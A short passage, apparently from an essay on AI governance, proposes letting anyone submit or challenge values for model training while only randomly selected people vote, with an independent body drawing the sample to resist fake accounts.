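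A developer could keep most of a random panel's protection and recover some of the openness that a panel gives up. Anyone could propose values or challenge results, but only randomly selected people would vote, and a body independent of the developer would draw the sample and assign the questions. Fake accounts could then submit many proposals but not many votes, and a small random panel could screen the proposals before the vote. For results that go straight into training, this seems a better way to involve the public than an open vote. It would cost more than an online poll, and most people who wanted to vote would have to accept not being selected.
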